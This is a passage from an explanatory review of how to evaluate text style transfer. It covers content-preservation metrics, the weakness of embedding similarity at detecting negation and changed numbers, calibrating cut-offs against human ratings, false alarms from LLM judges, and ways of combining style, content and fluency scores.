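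How well masking works depends on the list of style words. A long list will include some content words, and masking those can hide errors, while a short one leaves some style words unmasked, and they still count as changes. Mir and colleagues preferred a shorter, safer list.

No list of style words works well when style affects the whole sentence. For the train message, the eight words that have weights in the toy formality classifier can serve as the list. Deleting them from every text changes the overlap with the source as follows.

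| Output | Overlap, all words | Overlap without style words |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100% | 100% |
| Faithful rewrite | 19% | 17% |
| Altered rewrite | 11% | 14% |

The faithful rewrite loses one of its few matches because "sorry" is on the list. Most of its harmless changes, such as "about" for "around", are not on the list, so they still lower its score. The gap between the faithful rewrite and the one with the wrong hour shrinks from eight percentage points to about two. Mir and colleagues expected low content scores for any system on data such as formality, where style and content words are harder to separate.

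### How the choice of test texts changed the verdict

Earlier comparisons had found LLM judges and similarity scores about equally good, although a judge should have an advantage because its prompt can name the requested style. Pauli and colleagues suspected that the test data were responsible for this result.

They first collected six existing datasets with human ratings, covering sentiment, formality, simplification, the rewriting of inappropriate arguments, and the rewriting of medical text for experts or lay readers. Some of the rated rewrites came from style-transfer systems and others from human writers.

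They then built their set of 500 rewrites, two for each source sentence. The bold rewrite changes the style a lot but keeps the content. The timid rewrite changes the style only a little and stays close to the original wording, but introduces an error by replacing a key fact, leaving one out or adding one that the source does not support.

The researchers wrote 100 of the rewrites by hand, for sentiment and detoxification. GPT-4o-mini produced the other 400 by making headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and informal messages formal. It inserted the errors in a separate step.

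In one example, the task is to make the source sentence "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. In the first rewrite, the great presidents of the two countries strengthen important ties over lunch. In the second, the Chinese president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady. Only 25% of the words in the first rewrite occur in the source, compared with 55% in the second, even though the second has the wrong guest. The first isn't perfectly faithful either, since the source does not mention stronger ties.

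The table gives average Pearson correlations with human ratings of content preservation. Every score compares the output with its source.

| Score | System outputs | Human-written outputs | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
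| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Prompted Llama 3 70B | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

On system outputs, BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with people slightly better than the LLM judge did. On the new set, embedding cosine similarity had almost no correlation with the human ratings, while the judge's correlation was 0.82. BLEU's correlation was negative. It was −0.82 on the 50 sentiment rewrites, where people tended to give higher ratings to rewrites that shared fewer words with the source.

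QuestEval generates questions about a text and tests whether the answers from the source and the output match, rather than comparing wording directly. It did worse than BLEURT on the new set as a whole, although its method ought to catch errors such as a wrong guest or a wrong hour.

In the formality dataset, the cosine similarity between output and reference correlated less strongly with human ratings (0.40) than the cosine similarity between output and source (0.69). This fits the paper's objection to reference-based scoring.

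The judge's correlations may be somewhat inflated, because a language model wrote most of the test set and its deliberate errors may be easier to recognise than a real system's accidental ones. The correlations were 0.80 and 0.72 on the parts written by hand, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 on the generated parts. Any such inflation is still far too small to explain the gap between the judge and the similarity scores.

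These figures come from the first version of the study, dated February 2025. The published version, *Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025), keeps the main conclusion. It attributes the high correlations of similarity scores to the existing test data and finds that suitable scores account for the requested style.

### Why the older data flattered similarity

Pauli and colleagues suggest that, in the older data, good system outputs happened to stay close to the source and bad ones strayed from it, so better outputs also had higher similarity scores. They add that the human-written outputs probably contained few serious errors, which left less variation in content for any score to detect.

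A simple model shows how the same score can look good or bad. Suppose a system changes s words to alter the style and e words by mistake. The similarity score falls by one for every changed word, and the human rating of content falls by one for every mistaken word. Then

covariance(similarity, rating) = variance(e) + covariance(s, e)

If four outputs each have two style changes and have 0, 1, 2 and 3 mistakes, the covariance of s and e is zero because the number of style changes doesn't vary, and the correlation between similarity and the ratings is 1. If instead two outputs have six style changes and no mistakes, and the other two have one style change and two mistakes, the variance of e is 1 but the covariance of s and e is −2.5. Their sum is negative, and the correlation is −1.

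The new test set resembles the second case by design. It pairs close wording with errors and heavy rewording with faithful content, so a score that only rewarded rewording would do well on much of it. The cosine's 0.01, like the 0.62, is therefore not a fixed property of the measure. It shows that similarity can fail badly when systems reword heavily. How often that happens depends on the systems being tested.

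On the older data, similarity scores often ranked whole systems much as people did. Kendall's τ between the cosine's ranking and the human one was 0.71 for formality and 0.87 for the rewriting of arguments. BLEU's τ was also 0.87 for arguments, but only 0.36 for formality, which was not significant. No score gave a significant result on the simplification or medical data, probably because there were too few systems. The rankings also depend on how the amount of rewording relates to quality. A new system that rewords heavily but accurately will have a lower average similarity than one that changes less but makes more mistakes.

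### A score that includes the requested style

Pauli and colleagues also propose a score of their own. A language model receives the source with three different instructions, which are to rewrite it in the target style, to paraphrase it and to repeat it. The model does not write anything. Instead, the evaluator feeds in the existing output and records the probability of each of its tokens under each instruction. The content score is

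C = (1/n) × Σᵢ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

where n is the number of tokens in the output. A token counts as justified if at least one of the three tasks makes it probable. The score falls sharply for a token that is improbable under all three, because neither the requested style nor a paraphrase nor a copy would explain it.

Here is how this works for the end of the train message, with invented probabilities.

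| Token | Style rewrite | Paraphrase | Repeat | Log of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approximately | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.001 | −1.20 |
| six | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| nine | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The average is −0.65 for "approximately six" and −2.90 for "approximately nine". The word "approximately" lowers the average only slightly because the instruction to be formal makes that word likely.

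With a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters, this score had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings on the new test set, far above every similarity score. A version with 3 billion parameters reached 0.47. On system outputs, the larger version averaged 0.59, slightly below the plain cosine. On the sentiment part of the new set, its correlation was only 0.09. Like perplexity, the score also penalises faithful but unusual phrases, since all three probabilities are low for them.

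In the first version, the prompted judge did better on the new set, though it is unclear how much larger that model was. The main text gives its size as 70 billion parameters, but an appendix names the 8-billion version. According to the published abstract, the likelihood method agrees with people better than a prompted model of similar size does.

A companion formula scores style strength by subtracting the higher of the paraphrase and repeat probabilities from the style probability for each token, then averaging the differences. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its correlations with human ratings of style ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 across six datasets, which is too uneven to use the formula without first checking it on the data at hand.

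### Separating wording from meaning

The new test set doesn't show why the cosine fails, because bold wording and faithful content always occurred together in it. Embeddings might contain too little information about meaning, or differences in wording might outweigh that information.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines checks in software agents that compare two texts by cosine similarity and act on a fixed cut-off, for example to confirm that a rewritten instruction still means the same. To separate meaning from wording, Frias crossed meaning with lexical overlap, giving each original sentence four variants. For "I will arrive at about six", these could be:

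| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "I shall arrive at about six." | "Expect me around 6." |
| Opposite meaning | "I will not arrive at about six." | "Don't expect me around 6." |

The 80 pairs came from ten original sentences for each of two tasks. One task was to decide whether two hypotheses agree, and the other was whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Frias measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The overlaps were balanced between the two meanings for every original sentence.

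The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. If two same-meaning pairs score 0.9 and 0.7, and two opposite pairs score 0.8 and 0.6, the same-meaning pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and always ranking the opposite pair higher gives 0.

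Frias tested nine set-ups of seven encoders.

| What the cosine had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Close wording from distant wording, with meaning held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Same meaning from opposite meaning, with overlap held constant | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Distant paraphrases from close reversals | 0 to 0.040 |

The cosine detected differences in wording almost perfectly, partly because the close and distant variants differed so much in word overlap. When Frias compared variants with smaller differences in overlap, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.93. Detection of meaning ranged from no better than chance to fairly good, depending on the encoder.

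The last row shows the results without the balanced design. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or swapping a word, but they replace many words when they paraphrase it fully. In Frias's texts, the Jaccard overlap with the original was about 0.72 for a natural reversal and 0.06 for a full paraphrase. A test set of naturally written examples therefore tends to confuse changes in wording with changes in meaning, and here it made every encoder appear to treat reversals as closer in meaning to the original than paraphrases.

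Frias made the same mistake. It first reported that reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating the sentence did, in 180 of 180 comparisons. Frias withdrew the claim after a later review pointed out that the restatements shared far fewer words with the original than the reversals did. With word overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

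The best encoders are sensitive to meaning. At a matched overlap of about 0.72, the encoder bge separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.900 on one task and 0.790 on the other, and the encoder mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.820. Evaluators can't rely on this in practice because real outputs don't have matched overlap. Even with a good encoder, a faithful rewrite that changes much of the wording will often have a lower cosine than one that changes little but contains an error.

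Correcting the cosine for overlap did not work reliably. Frias fitted a model that used both numbers and tested it on two other sets of instructions. It scored 0.750 on the first and 0.533 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. Overlaps for the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so the relation between wording and meaning had changed with the authoring session. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set but performed at chance level on the second.

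These numbers are rough because each combination of meaning and wording had only ten pairs per task. The 95% interval for bge's 0.900, for example, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. A single annotator labelled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts. The texts were short instructions about software and clinical work, so results for reviews or emails could differ. The strong effect of wording is much better supported than the ranking of the encoders.

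### Negation

Larger studies of negation also find that encoders give it too little weight. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight recent encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then compared the cosine between the original sentence and its partner with the cosine between the original sentence and its negation.

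Among pairs that people considered nearly equivalent, the paraphrase had a higher cosine with the original than the negated sentence did in 77% of cases on average, and in 84% with the best encoder, mxbai. Among pairs that people rated 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are roughly equivalent but differ in some details, the negated sentence had the higher cosine about half of the time.

A success rate of 77% is far better than the near-zero AUROC for close reversals in Frias's study. The difference probably comes from how heavily the paraphrases were reworded. One of Cao's pairs is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", with a Jaccard overlap of 0.5. Frias's full paraphrases had an overlap of about 0.06, so their different wording lowered their similarity scores much more. A high success rate on mild paraphrases is therefore weaker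 evidence for systems that reword more thoroughly.

Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which the encoder has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negation with antonyms. For instance, "not cold" may be a paraphrase of "warm", while "not warm" reverses its meaning. The eight encoders averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. Two older encoders scored at chance.

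Encoders built on large language models did not always do better. One with 7 billion parameters, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82%, the highest score in the study, but another of similar size reached only 59%, less than some encoders with a few hundred million parameters. Newer or larger encoders therefore need a separate test for negation.

Information about negation seems to be present in the vectors but to have little influence on the cosine. Each position in the vectors contributes one term to the cosine. Cao took sets of three sentences (an original, a paraphrase and a negation) and subtracted each position's contribution to the negation's cosine from its contribution to the paraphrase's. If vₖ is the average difference for position k, scaled so that the largest is 1, its weight is

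wₖ = e^(a × vₖ) / Σᵢ e^(a × vᵢ)

A larger value of *a* puts more weight on the positions that help recognise negation. Multiplying the vectors by these weights leaves the encoder unchanged. Weights learned from 200 examples of the harder test raised average accuracy on that test from 59% to 74%.

The gain was much smaller when the training examples were of a different kind. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on the harder test by only about two percentage points. They also lowered agreement with general human ratings of similarity by about 0.01 in Pearson's r. An evaluator could use such weights to measure content preservation, but would need training examples that resemble the errors in the outputs. Reweighting also doesn't identify which changes the user requested.

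### Numbers and names

Changing a number is an even smaller edit than adding "not", because the sentence can keep the same structure and length. Frias tested one deployed check on 56 instructions whose meaning had changed, using two sets of texts. The check was supposed to flag any cosine below 0.60, but all 56 instructions scored at least 0.832, so every one passed. One instruction to "withhold the study drug" had become an instruction to "administer" it, with a cosine of 0.96.

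The table compares these changes with faithful rewrites. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the faithful rewrites tended to have the lower cosines.

| Change of meaning | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Altered quantities were harder to detect than negations in both sets. Overlap was not balanced in these texts, though, so part of the difference reflects how little each kind of change alters the wording. The results suggest that embedding similarity may miss changed quantities, but with so few examples of each kind, they don't establish how poorly encoders represent numbers.

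Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with many kinds of changed statements, in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*. They had a language model reword pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations, either faithfully or with a significant change of meaning, then searched the regulations for the closest match to each reworded pair. The cut-offs left about half of the cases undecided. Among the cases each method decided, plain cosine similarity between pairs detected 75% of the altered statements, while three methods that used the change in embedding from one sentence to the next detected 93% to 99%.

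The plain cosine produced almost no false positives, so it had some use as a detector. The task also differed from style transfer, because the program had to search a large collection instead of comparing an output with its known source. Some alterations were blatant, such as adding "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances" to a rule. Subtle changes to an amount or a date would probably be harder to find.

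There is less evidence on names. The test set by Pauli and colleagues includes rewrites that swap one person for another, such as the first lady for the Brazilian president, but their correlations combine these substitutions with omissions and additions. To test whether an encoder detects changed names, a researcher could use Frias's design, changing a name in some rewrites and making an equally small but harmless edit in others. Developers seldom include even simple tests of this kind. Frias inspected the test suites of four software components that rely on similarity, and none contained a pair of texts with shared wording but opposite meanings.

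## Where should cut-offs be set, and how are several scores joined?

Evaluators often need a cut-off to turn a proxy's score into a decision, such as whether to accept an output or send it to a person for review. To rank systems, they may also want to combine the scores for style, content and fluency into one number. Many common cut-offs are round numbers with no stated basis in human ratings, and one common way of combining scores can reward a system that never does the task.

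### Cut-offs in common use

For classifiers, the usual cut-off is a probability of 0.5, which Fu and colleagues used for style, but some developers adjust it. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used cut-offs of 0.5 for Russian, 0.3 for German and Spanish, and 0.25 for French to select toxic sentences for rewriting. They did not tie these values to human ratings.

Cut-offs for cosine similarity vary more. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulated web forum with a real one and treated two topics as a match if their cosine was at least 0.50. 99.6% of the simulated topics had a match, so the cut-off excluded almost nothing. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) discarded training pairs with a similarity below 0.7. *What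 Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) mentions 0.8 as a typical value for semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one.

Human ratings also need a cut-off if researchers want to report a success rate. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018) counted an output as successful if a rater gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for grammar, content and style. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) used the same rule in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, and *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Deep Generative Models* (2023) also required at least 4 on every quality. In the first table of illustrative ratings for the train message, only the faithful rewrite passes.

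The cut-off of 4 is a convention, even though the ratings come from people. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, rewrites by human writers passed only 75% of the time for Yelp reviews, 44% for Amazon reviews and 56% for image captions. Raters judged each output largely by comparison with the others in the same batch. A success rate of 29% is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for human writers in that batch, and it isn't comparable with rates from other datasets.

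In machine translation, researchers have derived cut-offs from human data. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) used human ratings for 6,530 pairs of systems to study how large a lead in average score a system needs over another before people are likely to prefer it too. For each size of lead, they took the 300 pairs closest to it, counted how often the proxy and people favoured the same system, and fitted a smooth curve. For CometKiwi, a reference-free proxy, a lead of 0.33 points corresponded to 70% agreement with people, and 0.85 points to 90%. BLEU did not reach 90% agreement at any size of lead.

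These values apply to averages over whole systems and cannot be used to filter single outputs. They also depend on which systems are compared. A lead of 2 BLEU points matched human judgement about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Kocmi and colleagues' curves, when applied to public WMT data, underestimated agreement for one proxy and greatly overestimated it for another.

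### Choosing a cut-off from labelled examples

Suppose people have labelled 20 rewrites and found that five lost part of the meaning. A content proxy scores the same rewrites, and the evaluator flags any that score below a cut-off as possible failures. The five failures score 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.78. Six of the good rewrites score 0.52, 0.58, 0.64, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.76, and the other nine score above 0.80.

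Two numbers describe the result:

precision = failures flagged / all rewrites flagged

recall = failures flagged / all failures

| Cut-off | Failures flagged | Good rewrites flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 15 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 15 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 45% | 100% |

The best cut-off depends on how serious each kind of error is. If a missed failure is as serious as a false flag, 0.50 is the best of the four cut-offs, with three errors in total. If a missed failure is ten times as serious, 0.80 is best, with a weighted error total of 6, compared with 30 at 0.50.

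Some evaluators choose the cut-off that maximises a summary statistic, which avoids having to weigh the harm done by each kind of error. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists one such statistic, Youden's index, which is recall plus specificity (the share of good outputs left unflagged) minus 1. Here it is highest at a cut-off of 0.80, where recall is 1 and specificity is 0.6, giving an index of 0.6. The index weights the two rates equally, so it ignores both the harm done by each kind of error and how common failures are.

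Costs also show when 0.5 is the right cut-off for a classifier. If an output has a probability p of being a failure, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × cost of a missed failure > (1 − p) × cost of a false flag

If a missed failure and a false alarm are equally bad, the rule is to flag outputs whose probability of failure, p, is above 0.5. If a missed failure is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that 30% of the outputs with a p of 0.3 are failures. The earlier results for formality suggest that style classifiers often give inaccurate probabilities for system outputs.

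The evaluator in the example chose 0.80 after seeing the labels, so the recall of 100% is probably too high. A fair test would use the same cut-off on new labelled outputs. The new sample needs enough failures, because catching five out of five is compatible with a true recall as low as 48%, by the standard 95% interval.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports both kinds of error for an LLM judge that looks for invented code, such as calls to functions that don't exist. On 138 human-labelled responses, the judge found 93% of the cases, with a precision of 0.89. The researchers first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's answers, then re-examined every disagreement. Rechecking only the disagreements may correct real mistakes, but it can't lower measured agreement, only raise it.

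### A cosine of 0.8 depends on the encoder

Tacheny tested six widely used encoders on the STS Benchmark, which contains sentence pairs that people rated from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning. Tacheny rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and counted a pair as truly similar if its rating was at least 0.8. Of the 1,379 test pairs, 24.5% met this threshold. In the table, precision is the share of accepted pairs that were truly similar.

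| Encoder | Spearman's ρ with human ratings | Pairs accepted at a cosine of 0.8 | Precision, raw cosine | Precision after sigmoid calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
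| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

The encoders ranked the pairs almost equally well, but a cut-off of 0.8 accepted nearly five times as many pairs with gte-base as with all-mpnet. That cut-off was not a good one even for e5-base, the encoder with the highest correlation with human ratings. Its precision was 29.6%, compared with 24.5% if every pair were accepted.

Training packs an encoder's vectors into a narrow region, so even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine. The position of that region differs between encoders. People gave an average rating of 0.763 to pairs that one encoder scored near 0.8, but 0.189 to pairs that another encoder scored near 0.8. A cut-off copied from a paper may therefore be much stricter or looser with a different encoder.

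### Fitting cosines to human ratings

Calibration replaces each cosine with an estimate of the rating people would give. Tacheny fitted a separate function for each encoder on 5,749 rated pairs, minimising the squared difference between the function's values and the human ratings. Tacheny then tested each function on the other 1,379 pairs.

The simplest function was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

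g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

Here s is the cosine, a sets the steepness of the curve, and b moves it left or right. The curve reaches 0.5 at s = −b/a. Suppose one encoder has a = 10 and b = −7, and another has a = 20 and b = −17.5. A cosine of 0.8 becomes a calibrated score of 0.73 for the first encoder and 0.18 for the second. A calibrated score of 0.8 requires a cosine of 0.84 with the first and 0.94 with the second.

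Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and finds the closest fit that never falls as the cosine rises. Suppose four pairs have cosines of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and human ratings of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The ratings fall between the second and third pairs, so the method replaces both with their mean, 0.4. The fitted values are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. This flexibility requires more rated pairs, and the flat steps create ties.

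Tacheny also tried beta calibration, which fits a curve with three parameters. The choice between this and the sigmoid mattered little except at the top of the scale, where the sigmoid gave scores that were too low. No test pair had a sigmoid-calibrated score of 0.9 or more, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have rejected every pair.

After calibration by any of the three methods, a cut-off of 0.8 had a precision between 78.9% and 85.9% for every encoder, up from between 29.0% and 73.4%. The scores also matched human ratings more closely. Tacheny grouped the pairs into ten score bands and averaged the gap between the mean score and the mean rating in each, giving more weight to bands with more pairs. The average gap fell from between 0.042 and 0.359 for raw cosines to between 0.013 and 0.039 for calibrated scores.

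The gain in precision can come with a loss of recall. Calibration that keeps the order of the pairs has the same effect on decisions as moving the raw cut-off. The figures for gte-base imply that its raw cut-off of 0.8 accepted nearly every truly similar pair and most of the others. A stricter cut-off rejects more dissimilar pairs, but it may also reject similar ones, so recall either stays the same or falls.

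### What calibration cannot fix

An increasing function never reverses the order of two scores. If the altered rewrite of the train message has a cosine of 0.90 with the source and the faithful one has 0.80, any increasing function will score the altered one at least as high. This kind of calibration therefore can't correct for cosines that are high because the wording is similar, even though the meaning differs.

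Tacheny measured how often two encoders ranked two sentence pairs in opposite orders. This happened in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, depending on the encoders. Calibration reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same sentence pair from 0.181 to less than 0.08, but these differences in order kept the gap from reaching zero.

Calibrated scores also depend on the ratings used to fit the calibration. Tacheny applied the same functions to two other datasets, SICK-R and STR-2022, whose raters had judged how related two sentences were. The calibrated scores were too low, with an average gap of 0.064 to 0.111 on SICK-R and 0.079 to 0.140 on STR-2022. For three of the six encoders, the raw cosine was closer than the calibrated score to the human ratings on both datasets.

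One possible reason is that two sentences can be related without having the same meaning. "My train broke down" and "The next train leaves at noon" are both about trains, but neither could replace the other. The datasets also differed in their sentences and rating methods, so Tacheny could not isolate the cause. The encoders still agreed with one another much better after calibration, because the shift moved all their scores in the same direction.

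The same problem would probably arise in style transfer, where people rating general similarity may count a change from casual to formal wording as a difference. An evaluator who wants a calibrated score of 0.8 to represent a certain level of content preservation therefore needs to calibrate it on ratings of content preservation, collected for outputs like those the system will produce.

### Why most flags can be wrong when failures are rare

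Suppose a proxy catches 90% of failures and correctly passes 95% of good outputs. If 1% of outputs are failures, 10,000 outputs contain 100 failures and 9,900 good outputs. The proxy flags 90 of the failures and 495 of the good outputs, so only 90 of its 585 flags are right, or 15%. In general, with f for the share of failures,

precision = f × recall / (f × recall + (1 − f) × (1 − specificity))

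| Share of outputs that are failures | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The proxy is equally good in every row. Precision measured on a test set with many deliberate failures will therefore be higher than precision in ordinary use. Recall and specificity transfer better if the failures and good outputs in the test set resemble those in ordinary use. Evaluators can then use recall, specificity and the failure rate they expect to estimate precision.

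If the aim is to estimate how often a system fails, known error rates allow a correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of labels from an LLM judge, and takes the judge's error rates into account. The simplest correction of this kind is

failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

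When failures are rare, a small error in the proxy's false-positive rate, the share of good outputs it flags, has a large effect on the estimated failure rate. If the proxy flags 5% of good outputs, 90% of bad ones and 5.85% of all outputs, the true failure rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But if the evaluator had measured the false-positive rate as 4.5%, the estimate would be 1.6%.

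### False alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. After the tools respond, LLM judges check the responses, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or an unfinished answer. Staff then review the flags and decide whether to change the product.

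Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of them. Because the second judge could also be wrong, this figure shows how inconsistent the flags were but doesn't give the exact share that were false. In one case, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind a judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. A cut-off or prompt validated on one version of a model needs to be checked again when the model changes.

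The team chose a model for each of 21 judges and rewrote the instructions so that only clear and important failures counted. They also had many of the judges evaluate a response up to five times and flag it only if every run found a failure. Evaluation stopped after the first run that found no failure, which kept the cost low.

Flagging an output only when every run flags it is like raising a cut-off. If each run wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and catches 90% of failures, and the runs' errors are independent, all three of three runs will flag about 0.01% of good outputs and 73% of failures. In practice, repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same text, so both percentages will usually be higher.

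The team measured false alarms on 2,482 artificial test cases and checked recall on 570 deliberately severe failures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, lowest and highest judge | 73.3% to 100% | 100% for all |

The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test cases, so the 43 confirmed failures are about 0.08% of the total. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce over 500 false flags.

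The drop in flags is too large to doubt, but the size of the gain in precision is less certain. Rohlfs and colleagues checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, so the first check may have missed some real failures. They also chose the final settings on the same test cases, with no held-out set. The main text describes 20 of the 88 remaining flags as false, but a table note describes them as confirmed failures. The reported precision fits the main text.

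The result for severe failures is also limited, because some judges had as few as 12 severe cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true recall of 73.5%. The severe cases were meant to be unmistakable, so they don't show how many moderate failures the new settings miss. Rohlfs and colleagues accept the risk of missing moderate failures because the judges only guide later product decisions. They consider the unanimous rule unsuitable for live moderation, where a missed failure could reach a student.

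### Joining scores for style, content and fluency

Choosing between versions of a model by style score alone can favour one that writes nonsense. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, give an example from a model learning to make negative reviews positive. The source sentence complained about a host who led the guests to their table and left without a word. Early in training, the model returned "the food is the best and the food is the", and a classifier labelled 87% of its outputs as positive. Later, the model kept more of the source's content and average similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but the classifier labelled only 58% of the outputs as positive.

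Pang and Gimpel combined classifier accuracy (Acc), cosine similarity to the source (Sim) and perplexity (PP) in an adjusted geometric mean:

GM = ([100 × Acc − 63]₊ × [100 × Sim − 71]₊ × min([97 − PP]₊, [PP + 37]₊))^(1/3)

The sign ₊ means that negative values become zero. A system therefore scores zero overall if its accuracy is 63% or less or its similarity is 0.71 or less, whatever its other scores are. The fluency term is largest at a perplexity of 30. It falls at lower perplexities as well as higher ones because very predictable text is often repetitive or empty.

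In their results on Yelp reviews, the original model had an accuracy of 0.818, a similarity of 0.719 and a perplexity of 37.3. Its score is the cube root of 18.8 × 0.9 × 59.7, or 10.0. An improved model with the same accuracy, a similarity of 0.805 and a perplexity of 29.0 scored 22.8. Most of the difference comes from similarity, where the original model was barely above the threshold.

They derived the four thresholds from human preferences. Annotators saw 300 pairs of outputs and chose the better one in each. The fitting procedure then adjusted the thresholds to reduce

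loss = max(0, 1 − GM(preferred output) + GM(other output))

The loss for a pair is zero only if the preferred output scores at least one point higher. Fitting the formula to preferences is better justified than choosing round numbers, but the thresholds also depend on the classifier, encoder and language model. With another encoder, most cosines could be above 0.71, and the content threshold would then exclude almost nothing.

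Pang and Gimpel validated the separate scores and the combined one on single sentences from two tasks, sentiment transfer and rewriting between the styles of Dickens and modern fiction.

| Score | Comparison with people | Sentiment | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Share of matching labels | 94% | 84% |
| Cosine similarity | Spearman's ρ | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Negative perplexity | Spearman's ρ | 0.81 | 0.67 |

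Pang and Gimpel's combined score agreed with human preferences on 258 of 300 pairs (86%). They don't state whether these pairs were separate from the 300 they used to fit the thresholds. If they were the same pairs, 86% would be too high. Their correlations for perplexity are far higher than those for newer systems, whose outputs are mostly fluent.

To compare whole systems, the researchers also asked people to choose the better of two systems' outputs for style, content and fluency separately. The original and improved models differed by 0.09 in average similarity, and people preferred the improved model's content in 54.5% of cases and the original's in 2.5%. For two systems only 0.01 apart, the preferences were almost even, at 16.0% and 16.7%. This supports the content score at the system level but gives little evidence about the style score, because the systems had nearly equal accuracy.

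### Multiply the scores before averaging

A system can do well on every average without producing a good output. Suppose it returns two outputs. One is an exact copy of its source and scores 0 for style and 1 for content. The other is an unrelated sentence in the target style and scores 1 for style and 0 for content. The average for each measure is 0.5, and the product of the two averages is 0.25. If the evaluator instead multiplies the scores for each output before averaging, the result is 0.

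The difference between the two methods is the covariance of the scores:

average of products = product of averages + covariance(style, content)

Here the covariance is −0.25. Multiplying the averages ignores it, although it shows whether the same outputs did well on both qualities.

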